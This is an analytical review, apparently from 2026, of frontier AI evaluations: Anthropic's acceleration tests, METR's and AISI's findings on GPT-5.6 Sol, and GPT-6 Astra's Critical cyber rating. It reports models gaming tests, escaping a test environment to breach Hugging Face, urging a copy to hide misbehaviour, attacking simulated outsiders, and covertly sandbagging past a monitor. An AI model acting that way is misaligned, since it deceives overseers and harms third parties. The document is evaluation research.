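With the rule-out tests saturated, Anthropic introduced a test of whether its models were improving faster than before. It adapted a method from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score, even when different models have taken different tests. The method, item response theory, estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark on the same scale. In a common form, it predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

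$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If $a$ is 1, models that are two, four and six points above the difficulty score 88%, 98% and 99.8%. Easy benchmarks therefore barely distinguish between the strongest models, and most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview. Its combined score had a wide margin of error, although the data covered about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks.

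Anthropic plotted the scores of its best models over time, fitted one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and compared the slopes. Scores rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the later period, depending on where Anthropic started that period.

The ratio depends heavily on when the later period starts. As a simplified example, suppose scores had risen by one point a month until a new model added five points in two months. If the later period covers only those two months, its slope is 2.5 points a month, and the ratio is 2.5. If it starts four months earlier, scores rise by nine points in six months, and the ratio is 1.5. A single model can produce either ratio, and Anthropic does not know whether the faster pace will continue. The choice of benchmarks could also change the ratio.

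The test was meant as another rule-out evaluation. If progress had not sped up, Anthropic could have been fairly sure that AI was not speeding it up. But it had, so the company needed other evidence that AI was not the cause. It interviewed the researchers involved and concluded that human work explained the gains it could identify. This was its most direct evidence, but it withheld the details for commercial or research reasons, so most outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic also notes that the trend reflects what earlier models may have contributed to building Mythos Preview, not what Mythos Preview will contribute to its successors.

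In a separate survey, technical staff estimated that the model made them, on average, about four times as productive as they would be without AI assistance. Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to try out their ideas. Doubling the pace would take a productivity gain of roughly 40 times.

If progress grows as a fixed power $k$ of researchers' productivity, that estimate implies

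$$40^k = 2, \qquad k \approx 0.19, \qquad 4^{0.19} \approx 1.3$$

so a fourfold gain in productivity would speed up progress by only about 30%. If $k$ were 0.5, the same gain would double the pace. Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends heavily on a quantity that is hard to measure, as well as on staff being able to judge their own productivity.

### The staff survey and METR's objections

Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not reached the research threshold mainly because of its own experience using the model. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, judged that the model was not close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. Anthropic published examples of failures to illustrate this. In one, the model finished an optimisation task and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code until it got a lucky measurement.

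An outside test gave a more favourable picture of the model's research skills. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to do this. But the project was unusually easy to check. The model also had little time to run experiments, so the result is a lower bound on what it could do.

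Anthropic also surveyed 18 people about the model's strengths and weaknesses. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question further with the participants, as they had with the previous model, but it did not do so this time.

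The company said the results were consistent with the model not being a replacement for an entry-level employee. Zvi objects in *Claude Mythos* that the survey needed to rule out the possibility that the model was such a replacement, and it didn't. The survey was also weak as an opinion poll, because if the 18 had been a random sample of staff, one yes would be compatible with up to 24% of all staff agreeing.

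METR (2026) raised similar objections in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, which had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models was very low. METR found the staff survey too small, its answer options too coarse and its framing flawed, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It also thought the argument had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

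METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based partly on later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. METR would probably have disagreed based on the original evidence alone. Anthropic planned to revise its report, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, updated to cover the expected changes, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

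The assessment of Mythos Preview addressed one of these objections by discussing the possibility that research speeds up without being fully automated, which Anthropic considered unlikely by default. The sample was still small. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion about automated research than it had been for any earlier model.

### Later evidence on the cyber skills

Researchers soon published harder tests of exploit writing. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Mythos Preview's results on two of them. In ExploitBench, models attack known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine's process for 21 of 41 flaws, and no other model with the same tools did so for any. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 flaws in widely used software, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 using the intended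 flaw, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

These results confirm Anthropic's April claim of a large improvement in writing exploits, but its claim of a similar jump in finding flaws is less certain. Project Glasswing's partners reported many more flaws after the model became available, but Epoch AI points out that the project also paid for much more searching, and earlier models might have found some of the same flaws. In the heavily tested code of curl, a program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's clearer advantage was in raising fewer false alarms overall and identifying the serious flaws better.

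### The attack on HAWK

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, reported that Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. Digital signatures let computers check who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK was designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a U.S. government standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years, but no real products used it.

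HAWK's security depends on how hard it is to recognise a disguised grid of points in many dimensions. Other researchers had already proved that efficiently finding a certain hidden symmetry in the grid would allow an attack. Mythos Preview found a usable symmetry. Breaking the smallest version of HAWK, a deliberately weak one its designers had provided as a challenge, then took about $2^{38}$ steps instead of $2^{64}$, about 67 million times fewer. The sizes intended for real use remained impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers had thought. Longer keys would remove much of HAWK's advantage in efficiency, and the designers withdrew it from the standards process.

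Human experts had come close to the same result. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), one of them said his own work had been missing only a modest step, and HAWK's co-designer Léo Ducas noted that a person reached similar results later that week. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), by an independent cryptographer, found that the attack used known tools more thoroughly but involved no fundamentally new mathematics. But the researcher who supervised the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, so the model supplied specialist skill that its user lacked.

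The tests described in April measured whether the model could solve hacking puzzles, exploit software flaws and attack simulated networks. Mythos Preview had also found weaknesses in cryptographic libraries by then, but those were coding mistakes, whereas the HAWK attack concerned the underlying mathematics. Judging by the April assessment, Anthropic had never tested the model's ability to find mathematical attacks of this kind.

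Testing for this skill would have been difficult. Several copies of the model, working together, took about 60 hours to find and check the attack, at a cost of roughly $100,000, whereas AISI's attempts in its study of larger token budgets cost about $10 on average. A cheaper test could easily have missed the skill by accepting the model's first answer. In a second case, on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, Mythos Preview first answered that the known attacks could not be improved. After a researcher urged it to look for new ideas and to stop changing the target, it found a way to speed up an attack on a weakened version of AES by a factor of 200 to 800.

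Checking the AES result took two researchers almost a month because the attack is still far too slow to run. HAWK was easier to check because the code could recover a key from the weak version. Anthropic has since worked with academics to build CryptanalysisBench, a set of ciphers for testing this ability in future models.

### How Anthropic's risk ratings changed

In April, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe caused by misalignment in Mythos Preview as very low, although higher than for earlier models. It considered the model its best aligned so far, but the model was also more capable, so its rare mistakes could do more damage, and staff were giving it more independence. In June, Anthropic again rated the risk as very low for Claude Mythos 5. It had mistakenly written "low" in the summary of the system card and corrected this on 25 June.

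The rating rose to low for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said, as it had in its August 2026 Risk Report, that it had become less certain after recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cyber evaluations. The higher rating was therefore due to what models had done during tests rather than a new model crossing a capability threshold. Because "low" and "very low" are not probabilities, outsiders cannot check them against later events the way OpenAI checked its forecasts of misbehaviour in ChatGPT.

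## GPT-5.6 Sol: an evaluation that gave no usable number

METR had too few long tasks to measure Claude Mythos Preview well. OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, was even harder to measure because it cheated so often. When METR gave it the same tasks in June 2026, its estimated time horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models. A month later, OpenAI disclosed that Sol had been involved in a real security breach, which raised the question of whether the company had rated the model's cyber skills too low.

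### METR's access to the model

METR (2026) published its findings on 26 June, about two weeks before OpenAI's system card. OpenAI gave METR the final version of Sol and a "railfree" version, which apparently lacked the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its Codex coding agent and updated its answers to an earlier METR questionnaire about risk.

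METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. The two organisations had an informal understanding that this review would only protect confidential information, and METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

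### Three estimates from the same runs

METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method as cheating. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software, though it thinks prompts and the wording of tasks also affect the rate.

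| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon at 50% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The top of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, although METR has no task longer than 30 hours. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Its test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the previous November had been much more useful, with an estimated horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

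Each way of counting the attempts in which Sol cheated involves a different assumption about what it would have done if it had followed the rules. Counting them as failures assumes that Sol would never have succeeded, which probably makes the estimate too low. Counting them as successes gives Sol the same credit for cheating as for solving the problem. Leaving them out assumes that Sol would have done as well on them as on its honest attempts, which makes the estimate too high if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

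GPT-5.4 may have been a milder case in the spring. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-written news item by Smith, gives METR's figures for the model as 5.7 hours under the usual rule and 13 hours with cheating counted as success. The second figure is 2.3 times the first, compared with at least 24 times for Sol.

### Why a few long tasks matter so much

A small invented data set shows how this happens. Suppose a model attempts six tasks ten times each and cheats only on the two longest:

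| Task length | Honest successes | Cheating attempts | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 hours | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 hours | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 hours | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 16 hours | 1 | 7 | 2 |

Fitting METR's logistic curve to the invented data, with task length in hours, gives these values (the time horizon is again $2^{\alpha/\beta}$):

| Cheating attempts | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Time horizon |
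|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 2.796 | 1.189 | 5.1 hours |
| Left out | 2.470 | 0.832 | 7.8 hours |
| Counted as successes | 2.115 | 0.343 | 72 hours |

The other 49 attempts are the same in every row. If the 11 cheating attempts count as successes, the model does as well at 16 hours as at two hours, so the fitted curve falls slowly. The curve still gives a 68% success rate for the 16-hour task and doesn't reach 50% until 72 hours, which is more than four times the length of the longest task, so the data can't confirm or contradict that figure.

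Leaving the attempts out creates a different problem, because only three attempts remain on the 16-hour task. If one of the two failures among them had been a success, the horizon would rise from 7.8 to about 11 hours. METR's problem was worse, because it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks. It calculates intervals by repeatedly resampling its data. When a sample shows little decline in success on long tasks, $\beta$ is close to zero and the horizon becomes enormous, which probably explains the 11,400-hour figure.

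The other sources of error in METR's estimates are small by comparison. In March, METR estimated that the limited choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. It also estimated that reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

### How METR reached a judgement anyway

METR relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This evidence led METR to believe that Sol's software and research skills were "not significantly beyond the state-of-the-art". It concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

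The trend is the weaker of the two, though it is a fairly solid summary of many models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons of individual models were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

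Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. At that rate, a typical leading model would have reached about 24 hours by late June. That estimate falls within both of METR's intervals for Sol, so the data neither support nor contradict it. A trend also cannot show that a particular model follows it. For example, AISI's trend for cyber tasks would have badly underestimated Mythos Preview two months earlier.

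The benchmark scores are better evidence because they come from Sol itself. METR doesn't list the scores it saw, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several new research tests. One used 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. Sol did better than GPT-5.5 but solved only some of them. It was also much better than GPT-5.5 at speeding up the training of a small language model. When asked to improve an existing model, it often relied on a narrow set of strategies.

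Undetected cheating normally raises a score, so moderate scores are more reassuring when the model cheats. This doesn't hold where testers give cheating a zero, as OpenAI did on the last of these tests, because the model might have earned some credit without cheating. Sol could also have scored low on purpose, which is called sandbagging, but when Apollo Research gave it an incentive to answer questions wrongly, its accuracy did not drop. The main weakness is that METR had to rely on scores from OpenAI, which wanted to release the model.

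This evidence can't establish whether Sol was better than Mythos Preview, but it is enough to support METR's broad conclusion, because a model could be well ahead of its rivals and still be unable to automate a whole research programme. Later results also suggest that the conclusion was correct. By November, METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models designed new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not consider any of those designs useful.

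The time horizon was not a usable measurement. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 that September, METR (2026) used five selected tasks and asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research. In the title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

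### Cheating in AISI's cyber tests

Other testers had the same problem. In July 2026, Britain's AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* analyses cyber tasks in which a model must find a hidden string of characters by hacking, within set limits. AISI used another model to search the transcripts for actions that were out of scope or against the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

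| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These rates are lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some cases, and they are too imprecise to rank models with similar rates. GPT-5.4's rate comes from 475 runs, and with about that many runs per model, chance could easily produce the gap between Sol and GPT-5.5. OpenAI's system card, published earlier the same month, reverses their order, giving AISI's rates as 12% for Sol and 15% for GPT-5.5. Sol did not stand out in AISI's tests, although it had cheated more than any other public model in METR's, so its tendency to cheat seems to depend heavily on the tasks and instructions.

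AISI reads the transcripts behind its published scores by hand and believes no successful cheating has inflated them. Even if AISI had missed every case, a 12.6% rate of cheating could have raised Sol's average score by at most 12.6 percentage points. A time horizon can change far more because it depends heavily on a few long tasks.

Checking for cheating takes a lot of work, and AISI found no easy substitute. When asked, models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also an unreliable guide, since Sol's gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases and Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87%. AISI worries that outside testers under time pressure will not check properly.

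In a cyber test, counting cheating as failure can also hide the ability the test is meant to measure. A model that successfully attacks a system outside the exercise has broken the rules but has also shown real skill. One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a configuration error, and Sol's attempt to get around the error set off a security alert at the institute. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

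### The High rating after the July breach

OpenAI's system card of 9 July rated Sol High for cybersecurity, not Critical. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". A model is Critical if it can, without human help, write working exploits of every severity for many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

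To rule out Critical, OpenAI had Sol search for flaws in widely used, well-defended software for days at a time, with a large computing budget. Sol found promising flaws and turned some into partial exploits, but never produced a complete one. Outside tests also suggested that Sol was below Critical. The security company Irregular gave Sol 197 tasks involving unknown flaws in current products, and Sol solved 19, none of them at the highest difficulty. Sol completed The Last Ones, a simulated network, in seven of ten attempts, compared with two for GPT-5.5, but the network is simpler than real ones.

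According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI models under cybersecurity evaluation left their test environment in July 2026 and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

This does not show that Sol's rating was too low. OpenAI attributes the breach chiefly to an internal research model that it never intended to release. That model is about the same size as Sol, and OpenAI (2026) had earlier described it as more capable. Because several models took part, we can't tell from the outcome what Sol could have done alone. The models also had fewer safeguards than the public versions, so the breach is better evidence of what such models can do than of how the released Sol would behave.

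The breach weakens one argument for a lower estimate of Sol's skills, that success in a simulated network may not carry over to a real one. OpenAI also wrote that the incident implies that these "theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". High therefore looks right as a minimum rating for Sol, and OpenAI rated an updated version High again in August. It is harder to say whether the internal model had reached Critical, because the breach resembled the second part of that definition, an attack carried out from a general goal. The July system card covered only Sol and two smaller models in the same family, so readers could not have learned from it that OpenAI had a more dangerous model than the one it was releasing.

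### When visible misbehaviour is reassuring

METR found Sol's misconduct somewhat reassuring because the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed and reported it. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also detect more worrying tendencies, such as systematically seeking power or pretending to share its developers' aims. It gave OpenAI credit for monitoring internal use, sharing incidents, and not training the model to make its written reasoning look better.

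The argument is reasonable for clumsy misbehaviour but weak for careful misbehaviour, since the cases OpenAI caught are bound to be the easiest to catch. Another complication, reported in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, is that Sol mentioned it might be undergoing an alignment test in 16% of samples in Apollo's tests, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so.

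The July breach is also a reason not to rely too much on OpenAI's monitoring. One OpenAI team had seen some unauthorised activity in late May, but the company did not connect its models to the breach until 20 July, eleven days after it published the system card.

METR warned that a later model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying than Sol, because it might have learned to avoid detection. This seemed especially plausible to METR because OpenAI had reported that Sol sometimes told another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR believes ordinary testing before release cannot settle whether a model is hiding its faults, because outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. The question soon arose with GPT-6 Astra, which showed less visible misbehaviour than Sol in OpenAI's September simulation.

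## GPT-6 Astra: a Critical rating and the tests that followed it

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, eight weeks after it published Sol's system card. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, and results from AISI's hardest network test supported that rating three months later. OpenAI also called Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one that best follows its users' and developers' intentions. That claim is harder to assess because AISI found that one serious kind of misbehaviour was more common in Astra than in OpenAI's earlier models.

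### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened (well-defended) critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Deciding what counts as "many" or "hardened" requires considerable judgement, and no single test score corresponds to the threshold.

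On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

In biology, a year of further testing had not turned "cannot rule out" into a firm answer. Cyber skills are easier to confirm or rule out because testers can let a model attack real software on an isolated computer and see whether the attack works.

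Concern about Astra's abilities delayed its development and release. After the July breach at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, OpenAI had already stopped some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It then continued smaller-scale work but held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra, and restarted a large one only on 28 August. After the August judgement, it also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, even in training and tests.

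The breach would probably have caused part of this delay anyway. But OpenAI's policy also requires safeguards for internal use of a model this capable, so the threshold affected what the company could do before release. By contrast, Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in April went beyond what its policy required.

### The evidence for the rating

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview had gained full control through 21 of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that contamination may have inflated Astra's score, because its training data could have included information about the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded with a different one it recalled. The scoring was also generous, giving full credit for one success in five attempts.

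OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in the same engine, all of which became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra gained full control much more often than Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported, so it can't have remembered them from published accounts.

The most direct evidence came from OpenAI's security experts, who gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system to attack in a laboratory. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the work. Astra could use up to 64 helper agents. It produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts realised that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they had Astra try again on the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. On the operating system,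 it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours. In July, Sol had searched well-defended software for days without completing a working attack.

OpenAI also hired the security company Irregular, which tested both models on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. The table combines results from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* and the system card.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
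|---|---|---|
| Irregular's attacks on real products, all levels | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Irregular's long attack scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Irregular's evasion tasks, average success | 51% | 52% |
| OpenAI's test on software like its internal tools | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Working out how programs function without their source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |

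In Irregular's tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Its browser test, for example, had one of the browser's main defences switched off.

This seems to conflict with the attack on the official browser release in OpenAI's laboratory. The two testers may have meant different things by "hardened", or Astra may have needed the many hours and helper agents that OpenAI allowed. Failing all seven Elite tasks is weak evidence of a limit, because it is compatible with a true success rate of up to 35%. Irregular's predictions of task difficulty were also rough, and Sol did slightly better on Hard tasks than on Easy ones.

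OpenAI's evidence falls short of the threshold's first condition if read literally, because a browser and an operating system are hardly "many" critical systems. Irregular's results add more products, but no fully hardened ones. However, OpenAI did not rely on one score, and Astra was clearly better than Sol on all of these tests except evasion. A rating that was slightly too high would mainly have caused extra inconvenience for legitimate users, while one that was too low could have left a dangerous model with weak safeguards.

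### What ordinary users received

Anyone with access to Astra could use it for general work, but OpenAI at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It planned to admit more defenders later through a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue. On tasks that involved writing exploits to demonstrate a flaw, Astra completed 2.4% under standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue.

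The Critical rating therefore describes what Astra can do with few restrictions, which is much more than ordinary users can easily get it to do. How well the restrictions protect against misuse depends on how hard they are to bypass. On a set of cyber requests written to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol 59%, before OpenAI's other safeguards were applied. Four outside companies found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new bypasses that produced help with exploits, and the company says it added protections against them.

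### AISI's hardest network

AISI had tested Astra before its release. The system card reports AISI's tests of Astra's behaviour and of how easily others can monitor its reasoning, and OpenAI's log of later changes to the card does not list these tests as additions. But the card's cyber assessment names only Irregular as an outside tester. AISI's results on a cyber range came later, on 1 December.

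AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a company network with stronger security than The Last Ones, which Mythos Preview had been the first to complete. AISI built Zero Energy in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The builders of The Last Ones had planted a route for the attacker to find. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy has no planted route, and its design went through a security review.

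GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, took over the network in all 12 of its runs. This implies, with 95% confidence, that its true success rate there is at least 78%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs and that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. Sol never succeeded, although it had completed The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts.

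GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI put the median cost at $168. These costs would not deter many attackers.

Three features of the test made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not describe what a member of the public could do.
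- A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Nobody can tell from these runs how often they would have succeeded without it.
- No security team was defending the network. This may be the most important difference, because Irregular had found Astra hardly better than Sol at evasion, which presumably includes avoiding detection.

AISI still thinks the result supports the Critical cyber rating for both Astra models. The rating seems correct, because the test comes close to the second condition of OpenAI's threshold. The models had to find their own way through a fairly secure network and complete the attack without help. However, nobody has published a comparable test against active defenders.

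AISI's own expectations were less accurate. The institute had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

### Did Astra stay within its limits?

OpenAI based its claim about Astra's alignment partly on new tests of whether a model oversteps its instructions. One of them, informed by the Hugging Face breach, used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym. OpenAI planted a honeypot, a tempting target outside the assigned task that held an answer. A well-behaved model should leave the honeypot alone, even if it repeatedly fails at the assigned task. Sol made a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. In a rerun on a slightly updated version, the rates were 59.6% for Sol and zero for Astra.

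In another test, a second model blocked an action as unsafe. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. But when Astra met access errors or similar warnings during office work, it looked for a way around them in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. Two days before release, *Path to Astra* gave figures for the honeypot and the blocked actions, where Astra's rate was zero, while the 19% figure appeared in the system card.

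AISI tested Astra for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the intended target relies on. It gave Astra a very difficult simulated hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and an internet connection seemed to have been left on by accident. Other models simulated the tools and the outside world, so Astra could not reach any real system. In some runs, Astra attacked simulated open-source projects unrelated to the exercise and deceived their developers.

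| | OpenAI's honeypot test | AISI's test, internet not mentioned | AISI's test, internet more clearly forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target outside the task | A service near the exercise | Open-source projects | Open-source projects |
| Limit on the model | Implied | Implied | Stated |
| Runs in which Astra overstepped | None | 60 of 499 (12%) | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
| Comparison with earlier OpenAI models | Far less often than Sol | More often | None given |

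AISI reported in a post on 28 September that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's system card had already included the 60 cases. Yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the summary it published on release day, says Astra is better at "staying within its authorized scope" and does not mention AISI's result.

On 9 September, OpenAI cautioned that a model with no observed failures in its tests may still fail in other settings, and noted that the honeypot test involved only two planted services. This was nearly three weeks before AISI's post, so it was not a reply to the comparison with earlier models. But OpenAI was conceding that a rate of zero on the honeypot test is weak evidence of how a model would respond to a different temptation.

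### Why the two tests disagreed

Astra overstepped about 30 times less often when AISI ruled out the internet more explicitly, which fits OpenAI's claim that the model respects explicit restrictions. But the clarity of the instructions can't be the whole explanation, because the honeypot test did not state its limit either.

Astra's behaviour may also depend on the kind of misbehaviour a situation invites. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on honeypots like the one in the test, but its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Attacking a nearby service to get the answer closely resembles cheating on a test, so Astra may have learned to avoid that without learning to leave outsiders' software alone. Astra was also a more capable attacker than its predecessors, so it may have tried attacks that they would not have attempted because they were unlikely to succeed.

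In a subset of runs that were more likely to lead to overstepping, Astra's reasoning always covered what was in scope, so it did not simply overlook the limits. It often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, it had recognised that the messages were automated.

AISI's result is more worrying if Astra believed that the outside world was real. Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation, and it sometimes spotted the simulation's mistakes. If it attacks only when it rightly concludes that nobody can be hurt, the result is much weaker evidence about how it would behave in real use, as AISI acknowledges. But models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they overstepped.

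In its own work, AISI had seen agents take unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs of a single hacking challenge. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by Sol with its cyber safeguards off. Astra took none of them, but they make it harder to dismiss the simulated attacks as a product of the simulation.

The same doubt affects the tests in which Astra behaved well. Apollo Research found stated suspicions of being tested in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way, because these suspicions were so common and Apollo had so little time.

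In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, which is closer to ordinary use, Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol. Its rate was still lower after OpenAI removed the cases where either model wrote that it might be in a test. Astra searched for login details more often than Sol, but overall it probably oversteps less often in everyday coding.

OpenAI's pre-release claim about explicit restrictions therefore held up fairly well, including in AISI's test, but its broader claim that Astra stays within its authorised scope was too favourable. Whether Astra was OpenAI's "most aligned model" depends on how one weighs a large drop in common faults against a rise in one fault that could seriously harm outsiders.

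### Ratings that depend on failed tests

OpenAI rated Astra High but not Critical for biology, and below High for AI self-improvement. These ratings depend partly on what Astra failed to do. For example, Astra solved 78% of the 41 research bugs that OpenAI had also given Sol, which is below the score that OpenAI would take as a sign of High ability. On one biology test, predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, it scored at most 0.45, below the threshold of 0.75.

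Such failures are reassuring only if Astra was trying to succeed, and OpenAI's tests suggest that the company would now have trouble telling whether it was. OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor reading Astra's written reasoning detected the sandbagging on fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately missed, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would "likely be unable to catch it reliably" if Astra sandbagged covertly.

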